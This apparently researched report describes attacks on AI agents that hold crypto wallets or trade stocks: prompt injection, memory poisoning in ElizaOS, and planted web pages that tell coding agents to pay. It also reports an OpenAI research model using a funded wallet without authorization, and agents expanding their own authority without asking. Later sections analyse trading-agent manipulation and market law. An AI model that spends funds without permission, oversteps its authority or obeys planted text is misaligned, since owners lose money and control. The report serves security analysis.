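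In the Freysa contest, people openly tried to persuade an agent to give up its money. The agent went online on 22 November 2024 with an instruction never to transfer its funds. Each message carried a fee, which added to the prize. Zealynx reports that 481 attempts failed before the 482nd led the agent to misinterpret what approving a transfer meant. The winner received 13.19 ether, then worth about $47,000.

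One success in 482 attempts is a rate of about 0.2%, which would look excellent in test results. But if each message independently had that chance of success, at least one of 482 would succeed 63% of the time. The attempts weren't independent, because the contest's code was public and contestants could study it. Outsiders pay no fee to reply to an agent on X, so they can try as often as the platform allows.

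Lobstar Wilde, by contrast, seems to have made a mistake. An OpenAI employee built this trading bot in February 2026, gave it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". According to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026), within three days of its launch it tried to tip a stranger on X a small sum but gave away everything it held. The bot's own estimate of the amount was roughly $250,000.

Other sources report a larger loss. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) gives the operator's estimate of about $450,000 for roughly 52 million tokens, and *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a Cointelegraph headline that gives $442,000. Large holdings of an obscure token are hard to value, which may explain part of the gap.

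The stranger had asked for about $320. That request was untrusted text and led to the payment, but none of these sources describes a hidden instruction or an attempt to change the amount. The owner lost as much as in a theft, and a limit enforced outside the model would have stopped the payment whatever its cause.

An OpenAI research model also spent crypto tokens without permission when nobody was attacking it. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that on 26 June the model was updating a crypto trading app and, after failing to get free tokens for a test, used a funded wallet without authorization. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value.

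### False memories

An agent that rejects a stranger's command today may follow it next week if the command gets into its memory. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, studied this in ElizaOS, open-source software for building agents that trade crypto and post on social media. Bots built with it managed over $25 million at the time. The researchers write everything an agent considers at time t as:

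cₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ)

Here p is the user's request, d is outside data such as web pages and replies, k is fixed knowledge and h is the stored history of earlier conversations. Ordinary prompt injection usually changes d, which the agent replaces when it reads something new, while memory injection changes h, which the agent keeps and consults again.

Patlan and colleagues began with ordinary prompt injection. They connected an ElizaOS agent to X, gave it a wallet, and posted a reply asking it for 0.001 ether. The agent sent it, first on a test network and then in real ether worth about $2. The researchers then marked outside text as data and told the model not to follow instructions in it, which stopped the attack.

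This protection failed once they corrupted the agent's memory. A message on the chat platform Discord left a false record in the history, which the agent shared across all its platforms. When a user later made an honest request for a transfer on X, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address, and the user could not have seen the message that redirected it. Even without a false record, none of the prompt-based protections on X stopped a malicious request if the owner had recently made a real transfer, apparently because the request resembled something the agent had already done.

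To measure the effect more widely, the researchers built CrAIBench, a set of simulated crypto tasks such as transfers, trades and votes. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks and 564 planted instructions. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude, and counted an attack as successful when the agent did what the attacker wanted. Stronger models resisted better, and the success rate of prompt injection fell nearly to zero for Claude Sonnet 3.7. But memory injection still succeeded 55.1% of the time against the strongest model.

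Patlan and colleagues gave prompt injection an advantage in the comparison by wrapping the injected instructions in the most persuasive text from an earlier benchmark, while introducing the false memories with a neutral sentence. But they also placed the memories directly in the model's context. The 55.1% success rate therefore assumes that an attacker has already got a false record into storage and that the agent has retrieved it. A real attack can fail at either stage, so its overall success rate would be lower.

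A stored record has many chances to work, while a post that scrolls out of the news feed has only a few at most. Suppose an agent retrieves a false record before every transfer and obeys it 5% of the time. If the transfers are independent, the chance that it obeys at least once in 20 transfers is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The true figure may be lower because a model that rejects the record once will probably reject it again in similar circumstances. The attacker can also delete the original message without deleting the agent's copy.

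Additional training helped much more than cautious prompts. The researchers retrained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples of memory attacks, which cut successful attacks on simple tasks from 103 of 121 to two. The retrained model also completed 85.1% of users' tasks while under attack, up from 44.6%. The researchers did not report the same test for longer tasks, and attackers who knew about the training would presumably try something it didn't cover.

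The models in these experiments are now old, but the weakness persists. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, one by poisoning an agent's memory.

### Attacks and tests since July 2026

Criminals have started to write web pages for agents to read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two such campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. One used fake software documentation to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler ran its own agent on the page with 26 models, and four of them paid. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service that tracks crypto holdings. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake site as legitimate, but no model did when it could compare the fake with the real one.

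Mascellino mentions no agent that paid outside Zscaler's tests. Still, the price was only $3, a loss few owners would investigate. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack.

The strongest models now reject most crude attempts. *Proof-Gated Signing* had Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku operate a wallet in ten tasks each, six of which contained planted material. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports these results:

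| Planted material | Opus 5.5 | Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| False invoice | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Promotion of a fake trading pool | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Demand for an extra fee | Traded without paying it | Refused the whole task |
| Token giveaway that drains the wallet | Refused | Tried to comply |
| Request to hand over ownership | Refused | Tried to comply |
| Fake bridge in the documentation | Proposed a deposit | Proposed a deposit |

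A separate safety filter blocked Haiku's two attempts to comply. The researchers had truthfully told both models that the system was a test, which may have made the models more careful than usual.

The fake bridge was the only item that misled both models. A bridge is a service that moves tokens between blockchains, and a user who wants to move tokens needs its address, so this item looked the least like an order from a stranger. The difference between information injection and prompt injection matters little here, because the agent loses the deposit whether it believes a false address or follows a thief's instruction. Each model saw each item only once, so the table provides examples rather than reliable success rates.

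*I-HITL* (2026) tested agents that managed both a person's email and a wallet from Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC. It found that anyone who could email the user could spend from the wallet. The agents sometimes expanded their own authority without asking the user, and more capable models were no more reliable about asking first. Hostile emails had no clear effect on how often agents with a payment task expanded their authority. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 did so less often when they received a hostile email, because they recognised the attack and left the decision to the user. Circle's documentation now warns against letting an agent manage both email and a wallet.

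Some newer products by default require the user to approve transactions. With PayBox, a payment service for Grok announced in August, Grok prepares each transaction and the user approves it with a passkey, a login credential stored on the user's device (Fortune, 2026).

### How common such thefts are

Nobody has a reliable count of thefts by prompt injection. The AI Incident Database's entry for the theft from Grok's wallet, *Incident 1556*, rests on two news reports, although this was probably the most widely discussed case of its kind. SlowMist files the $440,000 Bankr loss under "social engineering", so a search by category for prompt injection among its 2,105 recorded hacks would miss it. Halborn, another security company, lists only hacks above $1 million in its review of May 2026, and both Bankr losses were too small to qualify. It counted twelve hacks, with total losses of about $68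 million.

Known thefts through language models are a small part of crypto crime. Fortune (2026) reported in August that attackers had carried out 207 crypto hacks in six months, and only a few public cases from that period involved a model following a stranger's instructions. But far fewer agents than people have wallets, and nobody knows how many agents do. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) surveyed more than 1,900 crypto projects that called themselves AI, but analyzed the trading performance of just 11 agent treasuries on the Solana blockchain whose trades could be publicly attributed.

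Blockchain transfers are public, so a large theft is harder to hide than a loss from trading on a false headline. But the ledger doesn't record why an agent paid. Even in the Grok case, CryptoSlate could not examine the attacker's original post, because somebody had deleted it. An owner who finds an empty wallet might reasonably suspect a stolen key and never check what the model had read.

In some thefts, the model itself behaves normally. Zealynx cites an April 2026 CoinDesk report that 26 routers, services that pass messages between agents and models, secretly added malicious commands. One of the routers led to the loss of $500,000 from a client's wallet. Better resistance to planted text would not have helped, because the commands came from inside the agent's own infrastructure.

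An owner needs the missing numbers to judge whether an agent is worth running. Suppose 20,000 agents control wallets and the public learns of 40 emptied wallets in a year. If those are all the thefts, the risk is 0.2% a year, an average loss of $20 on a $10,000 account. If the public learns of only one theft in 20, the risk is 4% and the average loss is $400, most of the $500 that a 5% edge would earn.

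## Whether attackers can turn misled trades into money

An attacker who tricks an agent into buying shares gains only if they sell it those shares or already own some that its purchase makes more valuable. Emptying the agent's wallet, by contrast, gives the attacker the money immediately.

The number of decisions an attack changes, the amount the victim loses and the amount the attacker gains can be very different. Suppose an attacker buys 300 shares of Harbour Foods at $50.00, then uses a false story to lead an agent to buy them at $50.10. The attacker makes $30. A week later, a real takeover bid raises the price to $55, and the agent is up $1,470 even though the attack worked.

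### What the victims lost

In their attack study, Wang and Saxena measured the attack's effect on the victim. They ran their reference agent day by day through two months of past prices for six stocks, giving it $10,000 of its own and letting it borrow another $10,000. A false item of good news typically led it to buy $16,000 to $17,000 of shares, most of what it could afford.

A single false item made almost no difference on average. The account ended $30 higher than without the attack after false good news, and $125 higher after false bad news. Repeating the false news throughout the two months had larger effects:

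| Stock | Repeated good news | Repeated bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | −$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| **Average** | **+$1,309** | **−$309** |

Agents misled by false good news gained because the attacker controlled only the direction of their trades. Most of these stocks rose during the test, so agents tricked into owning them made money, while those tricked into avoiding or selling them missed the rise. Micron accounts for much of the average, which falls to $590 without it.

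The gains also came with risk the owner hadn't chosen. Under repeated good news, the account's largest fall from its peak grew by an average of 7.9 percentage points, and by almost 17 points for Microsoft, where the victim finished $503 ahead. An agent that holds $16,000 of shares on $10,000 of its own money loses 16% of that money when the shares fall 10%. Six stocks over two months are too little data to estimate how often such losses would happen.

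Na and colleagues measured the dollar effect of changed decisions more directly. For each successful attack, they changed only that day's decision in the record of a simulated $100,000 account and recalculated the final balance.

| Attack | Decisions changed to the attacker's target | Average effect per attempt | Median effect per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding the risk manager's controls | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
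| Making one researcher argue for the attacker's side | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| Instructions hidden in social media posts | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| Fabricated news | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Reversing the trader's goal | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

The attack that almost always worked typically cost the victim no money. The account was always either fully invested in one asset or entirely in cash, and many of the changed orders left its holdings the same. When the holdings did change, genuine decisions on later days could soon reverse the change.

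This method suits a single attack but understates the effect of a long one. Na and colleagues also attacked the system throughout the first quarter of 2026, trying to make it buy. Without an attack, a version that decided by majority vote of three analyst agents finished 12.3 percentage points ahead of buying and holding the same assets. With fabricated news, its lead shrank to 0.3 points, a difference of about $12,000 on $100,000. Three other ways of organising the agents lost three to five points.

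The voting system's loss may reflect the market more than the attack. Without an attack, the system decided to buy on only 11 of 305 occasions and to hold on 293. It therefore probably built its lead by staying mostly in cash while prices fell, and anything that made it buy would have removed that lead. False good news helped most of the agents Wang and Saxena attacked but hurt these agents, and the direction of prices seems to explain most of the difference.

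None of these tests fully accounts for the cost of extra trading, which can be large. When Yan and colleagues reversed the signals in an owner's prompt, their adaptive agent made 391 trades in a month instead of 47. It still earned about $45 before trading costs. If the average trade had been $1,000 and the spread as wide as Harbour Foods', the 391 trades would have cost about $156 and left the agent with a loss. Market makers, rather than the attacker, would have collected that money.

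### How many agents an attacker needs

Wang and Saxena estimate that an induced order of about $16,000 would move the price of a thinly traded stock enough to cost the agent $5 to $20. That range fits a market in which every $1,000 of orders moves the price by 0.01%. A $16,000 order then moves the price by 0.16%, and the agent overpays by half of that on average, or about $13. For the six stocks in their test, which trade more heavily, they regard $5 to $20 as an upper bound.

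The study's figure of $10 per agent is a round estimate of what a well-funded attacker might collect. The experiment measured the agents' orders, but nobody in it traded against them.

A rough estimate of how many agents must read the same post needs some assumptions:

- The attacker buys shares at $50 before posting the false story, then sells 320 of them, worth $16,000, to each agent that believes it.
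- Each of those agents overpays by $10, and the attacker receives all of it.
- The spread is one cent, which costs the attacker $3.20 per agent.
- Half the agents that read the story buy. In Wang and Saxena's tests of event stories, 48% of all decisions became the action the attacker wanted.
- The attacker treats the legal risk as a cost of $1,000 per attempt, for example a 1% chance of losing $100,000.

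The attacker then earns an average of 0.5 × ($10 − $3.20) = $3.40 per reader, and needs about 294 readers to cover the $1,000. With Harbour Foods' four-cent spread, trading would cost the attacker $12.80 per agent, and the attack would lose money no matter how many agents read the story.

Even with 294 readers, few people would want to make this trade. The attacker has to buy about $2.35 million of shares in advance to supply 147 agents. If the stock typically moves 2% in a day, it moves about 0.3% in ten minutes, so the attacker would gain or lose roughly $7,500 by chance while holding the shares for that long. Adding readers doesn't solve this problem, because each additional agent requires more shares, so the chance gains and losses grow as fast as the profit.

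If the orders arrive within a few seconds of each other, Wang and Saxena expect their effect on the price to grow faster than the number of agents. Ten orders that arrive before anyone else responds could move the price ten times as far as one. Each agent would then overpay by about $100 instead of $10, for a total of $1,000. The attacker would need only about 20 readers and $160,000 of shares, and chance price movements over ten minutes would typically change the value of those shares by about $500.

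Twenty is probably too low for a real market. It is based on the attacker making every sale, but other owners would also want to sell at the higher price. The wholesale firms that fill many retail orders might also collect the extra money. The true number depends mostly on how quickly other sellers respond, and no experiment has measured that for trading agents.

Attackers could make more per agent from options than from shares because option spreads are often much wider. Suppose a thinly traded option on 100 shares is worth $1.20 per share, and the attacker's asking price of $1.40 is the lowest available. An agent that buys ten contracts overpays by $200, or 20 times the estimate for shares. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* argues that an attacker could repeat this because each trade would be small and look ordinary. A broker's ban on the riskiest options positions wouldn't prevent these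 trades, because the agent is only buying.

Practical obstacles make the $200 harder to collect. According to *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, an outsider can trade against the agent's order only if the order waits in an exchange's order book or enters an auction, but wholesalers handle most retail options orders. An attacker can learn an agent's habits from public trading records only if that agent accounts for much of the trading in the contract. Because the attacker has sold an option, they could also lose far more than $200 if the share price jumps, unless they pay to offset that risk. The paper derives this attack from how options markets work and doesn't report anyone profiting from it.

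### A simulated market

In their survey of trading designs, Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in one stock to examine what happens when agents' orders do arrive together. The stock's true value stays at $100. Whenever the price falls below that, a group of value traders buys 80 shares a second for every dollar of the gap. Each trading agent manages 300 shares for one investor and decides every four minutes, with the agents' decisions spread across that interval. The agents sell as often as GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash did in the survey's main tests.

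Ten minutes into the hour, a false report of an SEC investigation reaches about 93% of the agents. Without any agents, the headline lowers the price by 0.1%. Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5% below the true value, and ran each setting 50 times. With DeepSeek's decisions, the price crashed in:

- 2% of runs with 100 agents
- 30% of runs with 150 agents
- 92% of runs with 200 agents
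- every run with 300 or more agents

The other two models' rates were within eight points of these. In a typical run with 400 agents, the price stayed near $100 until the orders arrived about four minutes after the headline, then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes.

These numbers depend heavily on how thin the market is. If someone steadily sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price falls to $2.50 below the true value, where the value traders buy 200 a second. The simulation gave almost the same result, a fall of 2.6%. Three hundred agents own only 90,000 shares in total, but they sell within four minutes instead of ten.

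The crashes with 200 agents result from bunched orders and a volatile market as well as fast selling. About 187 of the agents see the headline and sell 56,000 shares in four minutes, or 233 a second. If they sold smoothly, the price should fall by only about $2.90. But each agent sells all 300 shares in one order, and several orders can arrive before the value traders have absorbed the first. Once the simulated market has become volatile, each share sold can also move the price down as much as five times as far, similar to what happened when buyers withdrew in the 2010 Flash Crash. In simulations without this increase, 200 agents never caused a crash.

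Splitting the orders also helped, by raising the number of agents needed to crash the price. When each agent sold in four equal parts spread over four minutes, 200 agents caused no crashes, but 400 still crashed the price every time.

Real agents also differ more than the simulated ones. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, the crash rate with 400 agents fell from 100% to 13%, although 600 agents still caused a crash in 97% of runs. Giving the agents five different investor personalities, such as a day trader and a cautious retiree, lowered the rate with 200 agents to 4%. The original 92% is therefore best read as the result for nearly identical agents on the same schedule.

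The number of agents needed to crash a market grows roughly in proportion to its depth. When the market was five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed it in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of the agentic accounts Robinhood reports, though the comparison assumes they would all trade one stock on one model's decisions.

That comparison makes the danger look closer than it is. The 1,500 simulated agents hold $45 million of a single stock, about 18% of the roughly $250 million in all of Robinhood's agentic accounts this autumn. At the average balance of roughly $1,700, more than 26,000 accounts would have to put all their money into the same company. In the original thin market, 200 agents hold only $6 million of the stock. It is more plausible that agents would hold that much of a small company that has become popular with them, but an attacker would have to find such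 a company.

### Who gains and loses when agents sell together

With 400 agents, the simulated false headline cost their investors an average of 5.2% of their holdings, or $1,560 each on $30,000 of shares. With 800 agents, it cost them 10.5%. These losses are far larger than the $5 to $20 estimated for an agent acting more or less alone, although the agents make the same mistake in both cases. An owner therefore can't judge the cost of believing a false headline by testing one agent, because most of the loss may come from other people's agents.

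The order in which agents sell also matters. The first to sell gets close to $100 and can later buy the shares back for less, while one that sells near the lowest price loses about 9%. The agents in the simulation sold 63% of their investors' shares at least 5% below the true value. An investor who kept their shares had no loss once the price recovered.

The 400 investors lost about $624,000 in total. Since the company's value hadn't changed, this money went to whoever bought the shares for less than they were worth. An attacker could have collected some of it by selling short before posting the headline. For example, selling 5,000 borrowed shares at $100 and buying them back at an average of $95 would earn $25,000 before costs. Wang and Saxena's simulation doesn't include such a short seller.

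A real attacker would face two difficulties that this example leaves out. The low prices last only a few minutes, and the attacker must compete with everyone else who wants to buy at them. The attacker also doesn't know how many agents own the stock and will read the post. With 100 agents instead of 300, a crash goes from certain to very unlikely, but the attacker has taken on the same short position and legal risk.

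Attackers therefore seem unlikely to profit from exploiting isolated agents that trade ordinary shares. The same attack with an equally convincing story could be profitable if several hundred similar agents owned the same thinly traded stock. Nobody has yet shown that such a stock exists.

Other investors can lose money even when nobody plants information. Wang and Saxena also simulated a large seller who disposed of 220,000 shares in five minutes. Without any agents in the market, the sale lowered the price by 9.2%. With 400 agents that followed DeepSeek's decisions, the price fell by 17.3%, because DeepSeek tended to sell after large falls once its position was losing money. The investors using those agents ended up 6.9% behind people who had held their shares. Agents that followed Luna's decisions didn't deepen the fall, because Luna never sold on price changes alone.

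The fall grew to 35.9% when the DeepSeek agents made a decision every minute instead of every four, because they sold again before the value traders had caught up. Anyone else who had to sell during those minutes would have received the same low prices, even if they had never used a trading agent.

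## Whether exploiting a trading algorithm is illegal

The earlier estimate of an attacker's profit treated the legal risk as a cost of $1,000 per attempt. The actual penalty could be close to nothing or several years in prison, depending on what the attacker does. An attacker might predict an algorithm and trade honestly against it, place genuine orders to provoke it, place orders they intend to cancel, or spread false information. Which of these the attacker does usually matters more than whether the victim is a person or a program.

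### Four acts and the rules that apply

In the United States, the Securities Exchange Act covers shares and options on shares. Section 9(a)(2) bans making a series of trades to get others to buy or sell, if the trades move the price or create the appearance of active trading. Section 10(b) and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 ban manipulation and deception, including false statements about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important.

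The Commodity Exchange Act covers futures, and courts have also applied its ban on fraud to bitcoin. Since 2010 the Act has explicitly banned spoofing, which it defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is modelled on Rule 10b-5 and applies to people who act intentionally or recklessly.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the Market Abuse Regulation forbids market manipulation and attempts at it, and Article 12 defines manipulation. The definition covers any trade or order likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or to hold a price at an artificial level. It also covers spreading information that a person knew, or should have known, was false. A separate EU regulation has applied similar bans to crypto-assets since the end of 2024.

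| Act | US shares | US futures and commodities | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting and trading honestly | Generally lawful | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
| Genuine orders meant to provoke | Section 9(a)(2), sometimes 10(b) | Rule 180.1 if deceptive | Article 12(1)(a) |
| Orders meant to be cancelled | Sections 9(a)(2) and 10(b) | Spoofing ban, Rule 180.1 | Article 12(1)(a) and 12(2)(c) |
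| False information | Section 10(b) | Rule 180.1 | Article 12(1)(c) |

These rules don't forbid traders from guessing an algorithm's next order. A trader could run the same public model as thousands of Robinhood customers, conclude that it will buy TSMC in the morning, and buy first, using only public information and their own money. Breaking into an owner's computer to read the agent's plans would be different. Predatory trading can be legal or illegal. A rival who sells because they expect a forced sale is only predicting it, but one who sells to push the price down to somebody's stop-loss is provoking it.

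American courts disagree about how far section 10(b) applies to genuine orders. One federal appeals court has accepted that an intent to move the price can make an ordinary trade manipulative, while others look for some deception beyond the trade. Section 9(a)(2) doesn't require a lie, but prosecutors have to prove the trader's purpose.

Spreading false information is the most clearly illegal method, and the forger of the Emulex press release went to prison. Wang and Saxena note that regulators apply existing manipulation rules to social media. The law is less clear on text that only programs can see, such as hidden words in a headline. An investor who never saw the words can't have considered them important, so American prosecutors would probably rely on the broader ban on schemes to defraud. England's Fraud Act 2006 covers false representations made to a machine, even if no person is involved.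 A planted instruction that empties a wallet is closer to theft or computer fraud than to market manipulation.

### Timber Hill

The best-known case about provoking an algorithm with genuine orders comes from Norway. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names the defendants as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. The two day traders did not know each other, but both noticed something odd about a market-making program run by Timber Hill, a unit of the broker Interactive Brokers. Information Age reported that Larsen told a newspaper a few trades against the program were enough to work out its pattern.

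The program raised its buying and selling prices after every purchase, however few shares the buyer took. According to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the traders first bought a fairly large number of shares from the program, then made several small purchases to push its prices up, and finally sold everything back to it. They also did this in reverse, starting with a sale. The trick worked because few other people traded these shares and the sequence usually took only minutes.

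Suppose a similar program quotes Harbour Foods at $49.98 and $50.02 and moves both prices 5 cents in the direction of each trade. A trader buys 1,000 shares at $50.02, then makes ten purchases of ten shares each, which together cost about $5,030. These purchases raise the program's bid to $50.53. The trader sells 1,000 shares at that price and the remaining 100 at $50.48, for a profit of $528.50.

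Between November 2007 and March 2008, one of the Norwegians did this 42 times and made 243,000 kroner before brokerage fees, or roughly $45,000 at the time. The other did it 30 times and made 156,442 kroner before fees, or roughly $30,000. The stock exchange's surveillance system repeatedly raised alarms, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares.

A district court convicted both men in 2010, gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days, and confiscated most of their profits. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. In May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

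All five judges agreed that the trades fitted the wording of Norway's ban on manipulation. The small purchases gave a misleading signal, because the traders wanted to change the program's prices and had no interest in owning more shares. The resulting prices were also artificial, even though they lasted only briefly. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2011 that one second could be enough, in a case where a trader set a price of €73 for a second and bought 4,350 shares before the price settled at €80.15.

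The majority acquitted the men by applying an unwritten exception for conduct that lawmakers had not meant to punish. Justice Webster, who wrote the main opinion, admitted some doubt, because the men had plainly intended to move the price and she could find no worthy purpose behind it. But they had traded openly and told no lies, many market participants considered the practice acceptable, and their small trades had done the market little harm. They had also led Timber Hill to correct its program.

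### Who should pay for a flawed program

Webster's most general argument was that a firm may knowingly choose an imperfect program. Fixing every flaw could cost more than occasionally losing money to a counterparty who spots one, so the loss is a business expense. She was reluctant to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to a program that its owner had chosen to run. Her reluctance seems reasonable when the owner is a professional market maker, and protecting such a firm would also weaken its reason to fix the flaw.

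Justice Tønder, in dissent, disagreed with the comparison to an ordinary bad trader. A person who traded that way would soon notice the losses and stop, but a program continues until someone responsible for it discovers the problem. The two men had exploited the flaw for months instead of reporting it to the regulator. Each time, they also created a false price that anyone else could see and use. The head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times because swings in one of the shares affected the bank's products.

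Tønder's argument about false prices seems the stronger one when other people rely on the program's quotes. It is weaker when a small agent overpays for Apple shares, because the agent's order hardly moves the price others see. The rules don't distinguish between these cases, however. They cover misleading signals and artificial prices regardless of who loses money.

Language-model agents also weaken Webster's argument in one respect. Timber Hill wrote its own repricing rule and could have changed it. A Robinhood customer who connects GPT-6 to an account did not write the model and doesn't know which headlines or price moves will make it sell, so it is hard to argue that the customer accepted a known flaw to save money. One could still reply that the customer chose to let a model trade unsupervised.

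The Norwegian court applied an EU directive from 2003. The Market Abuse Regulation, which replaced it in the EU in 2016 and has applied in Norway since 2021, would probably make a similar defence harder. Its basic definition of manipulation is almost the same. It still offers an exception only if the trader had a legitimate reason and followed a practice the regulator had accepted, and in Tønder's view the Norwegians met neither condition. But the regulation explicitly mentions algorithmic trading, and its list of possible forms of manipulation includes orders that start or strengthen a trend.

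A regulation also leaves national courts less room to make their own exceptions, which strengthens Tønder's 2012 argument that Europe's common rules should limit the unwritten exception. Regulators can fine people without a criminal trial, so an exception rooted in criminal law might not help the trader. A Norwegian court could still regard two small traders as too harmless to punish, but a trader who relied on the 2012 acquittals today would be taking a considerable risk.

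Section 9(a)(2) would also have fit the Norwegians' conduct rather well if they had traded American shares. They made a series of purchases to raise a price so that someone else would buy at the higher price. The buyer was a program, but it was trading on behalf of Timber Hill.

### Coscia and Sarao

Spoofing is easier to condemn because the trader displays orders they don't want anyone to accept. Michael Coscia was the first person an American jury convicted under the 2010 ban. In 2011 he used two programs that placed a small order on one side of a futures market and much larger orders on the other. The large orders moved the price towards the small one, and the programs cancelled them within a fraction of a second. Coscia made about $1.4 million in less than three months.

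Coscia's lawyers argued that the ban was too vague, since fast traders legitimately cancel most of their orders. The appeals court disagreed in 2017 and upheld his three-year prison sentence. It distinguished a trader who cancels because conditions change from one who already intends to cancel when placing the order. The evidence that Coscia intended to cancel was unusually strong. On one exchange, about 36% of his small orders were filled but only 0.08% of his large ones, and his programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy.

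Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, used a program that placed large sell orders for S&P 500 futures and kept moving them so that nobody would accept them. On 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, the program changed such orders more than 19,000 times, and Sarao made about $879,000. American investigators said he had contributed to the crash, though many economists doubt that he contributed much, because a large fund was selling heavily that afternoon. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and helped the authorities with other cases before a judge sentenced him in 2020 to the four months he had already spent in jail, plus a year of home detention.

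Neither defendant could have used the Timber Hill argument that he had traded openly, because a person watching the order book would have misread the false orders just as an algorithm did.

The American ban on spoofing requires an intent to cancel the order. A program's owner may never have formed that intent if the program learned to spoof without instructions, as the market-making algorithm in Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas's study did. Prosecutors could try to show recklessness under Rule 180.1, for example if the owner ignored warnings. European law leaves less of a gap because its rules are based on a trade's effects. Norway's Supreme Court explained that lawmakers chose this approach because they expected intent to be hard to prove.

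### Eisenberg and the Peraire-Bueno brothers

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg withdrew about $110 million from Mango Markets, a crypto platform whose software lent money automatically against customers' holdings. Using two accounts, he sold himself futures on more than 480 million of the platform's tokens, MNGO, at about 4 cents each. Then he bought MNGO on other exchanges until its price passed 50 cents. One account now showed a paper profit of more than $200 million, and the software let him borrow other customers' deposits against it. The other account had a matching loss, which he could abandon. Eisenberg publicly described this as a profitable and legal trading strategy, and returned about $67 million after negotiating with the platform's users.

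A New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024, but the judge overturned all three convictions in May 2025. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, so the judge ruled that prosecutors had brought the two commodities charges in the wrong place, without deciding whether the conduct was lawful. The judge acquitted him of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false statement to Mango Markets, whose software had no rule against what he did. Prosecutors could appeal the acquittal because a higher court could reinstate the jury's verdict.

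Anton and James Peraire-Bueno won a similar argument in a case about a trap they set for trading bots. The bots carried out sandwich attacks, in which a bot detects somebody's pending purchase of a token, buys first to push the price up, and sells as soon as the other person has bought. The brothers set the trap in April 2023 on Ethereum, where computers called validators add new transactions to the blockchain in blocks. According to ForkLog, they acquired 16 validator accounts for the purpose.

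The brothers offered purchases as bait, and the bots bought obscure tokens to resell at a profit. A bug in the software that passed blocks to validators let the brothers see the transactions early and change them. They replaced their own purchases with sales, taking $25 million in 12 seconds and leaving the bots with almost worthless tokens.

Prosecutors charged them with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and conspiracy to launder money. According to ForkLog, one prosecutor told the jury that no special law on blockchain fraud was needed, because people may not deceive others for gain on any network. The government also argued that validators implicitly promise to behave honestly. The advocacy group Coin Center (2025) filed a brief against this "honest validator" theory, and the DeFi Education Fund (2025) later supported an acquittal or dismissal. The jury could not agree, and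 Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025.

Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026, according to Reuters' account in the Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a lie that mattered to the outcome, and she found no evidence of one. The brothers sent some false data to exploit the bug, but Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, explains that this data didn't affect how the software behaved. The ruling spares them a retrial, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 凤凰网 in *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026). American prosecutors normally can't appeal against an acquittal that follows a deadlocked jury, so this case is probably over.

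Neither acquittal establishes that provoking trading agents in the stock market is legal. Clarke wrote that she was not deciding whether the conduct was moral or broke some law that prosecutors had not charged. She also noted that the brothers' transactions "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". Shares and futures trade on such markets, and some of the rules there can be broken without lying. Still, the two cases suggest that a person who exploits a flaw in crypto software without saying anything false has a fair chance of avoiding a wire fraud conviction in the United States.

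### What officials have said about AI trading agents

Officials have mostly treated agents as a possible danger to markets and paid less attention to people who exploit them. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chair Paul Atkins 13 questions about AI agents at registered brokers. Wang and Saxena quote two of the letter's concerns, "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior". Both are indirectly relevant to exploitation, since an attacker gains most when many agents react alike. Questions from the minority party put pressure on the SEC but don't create new duties for brokers or attackers.

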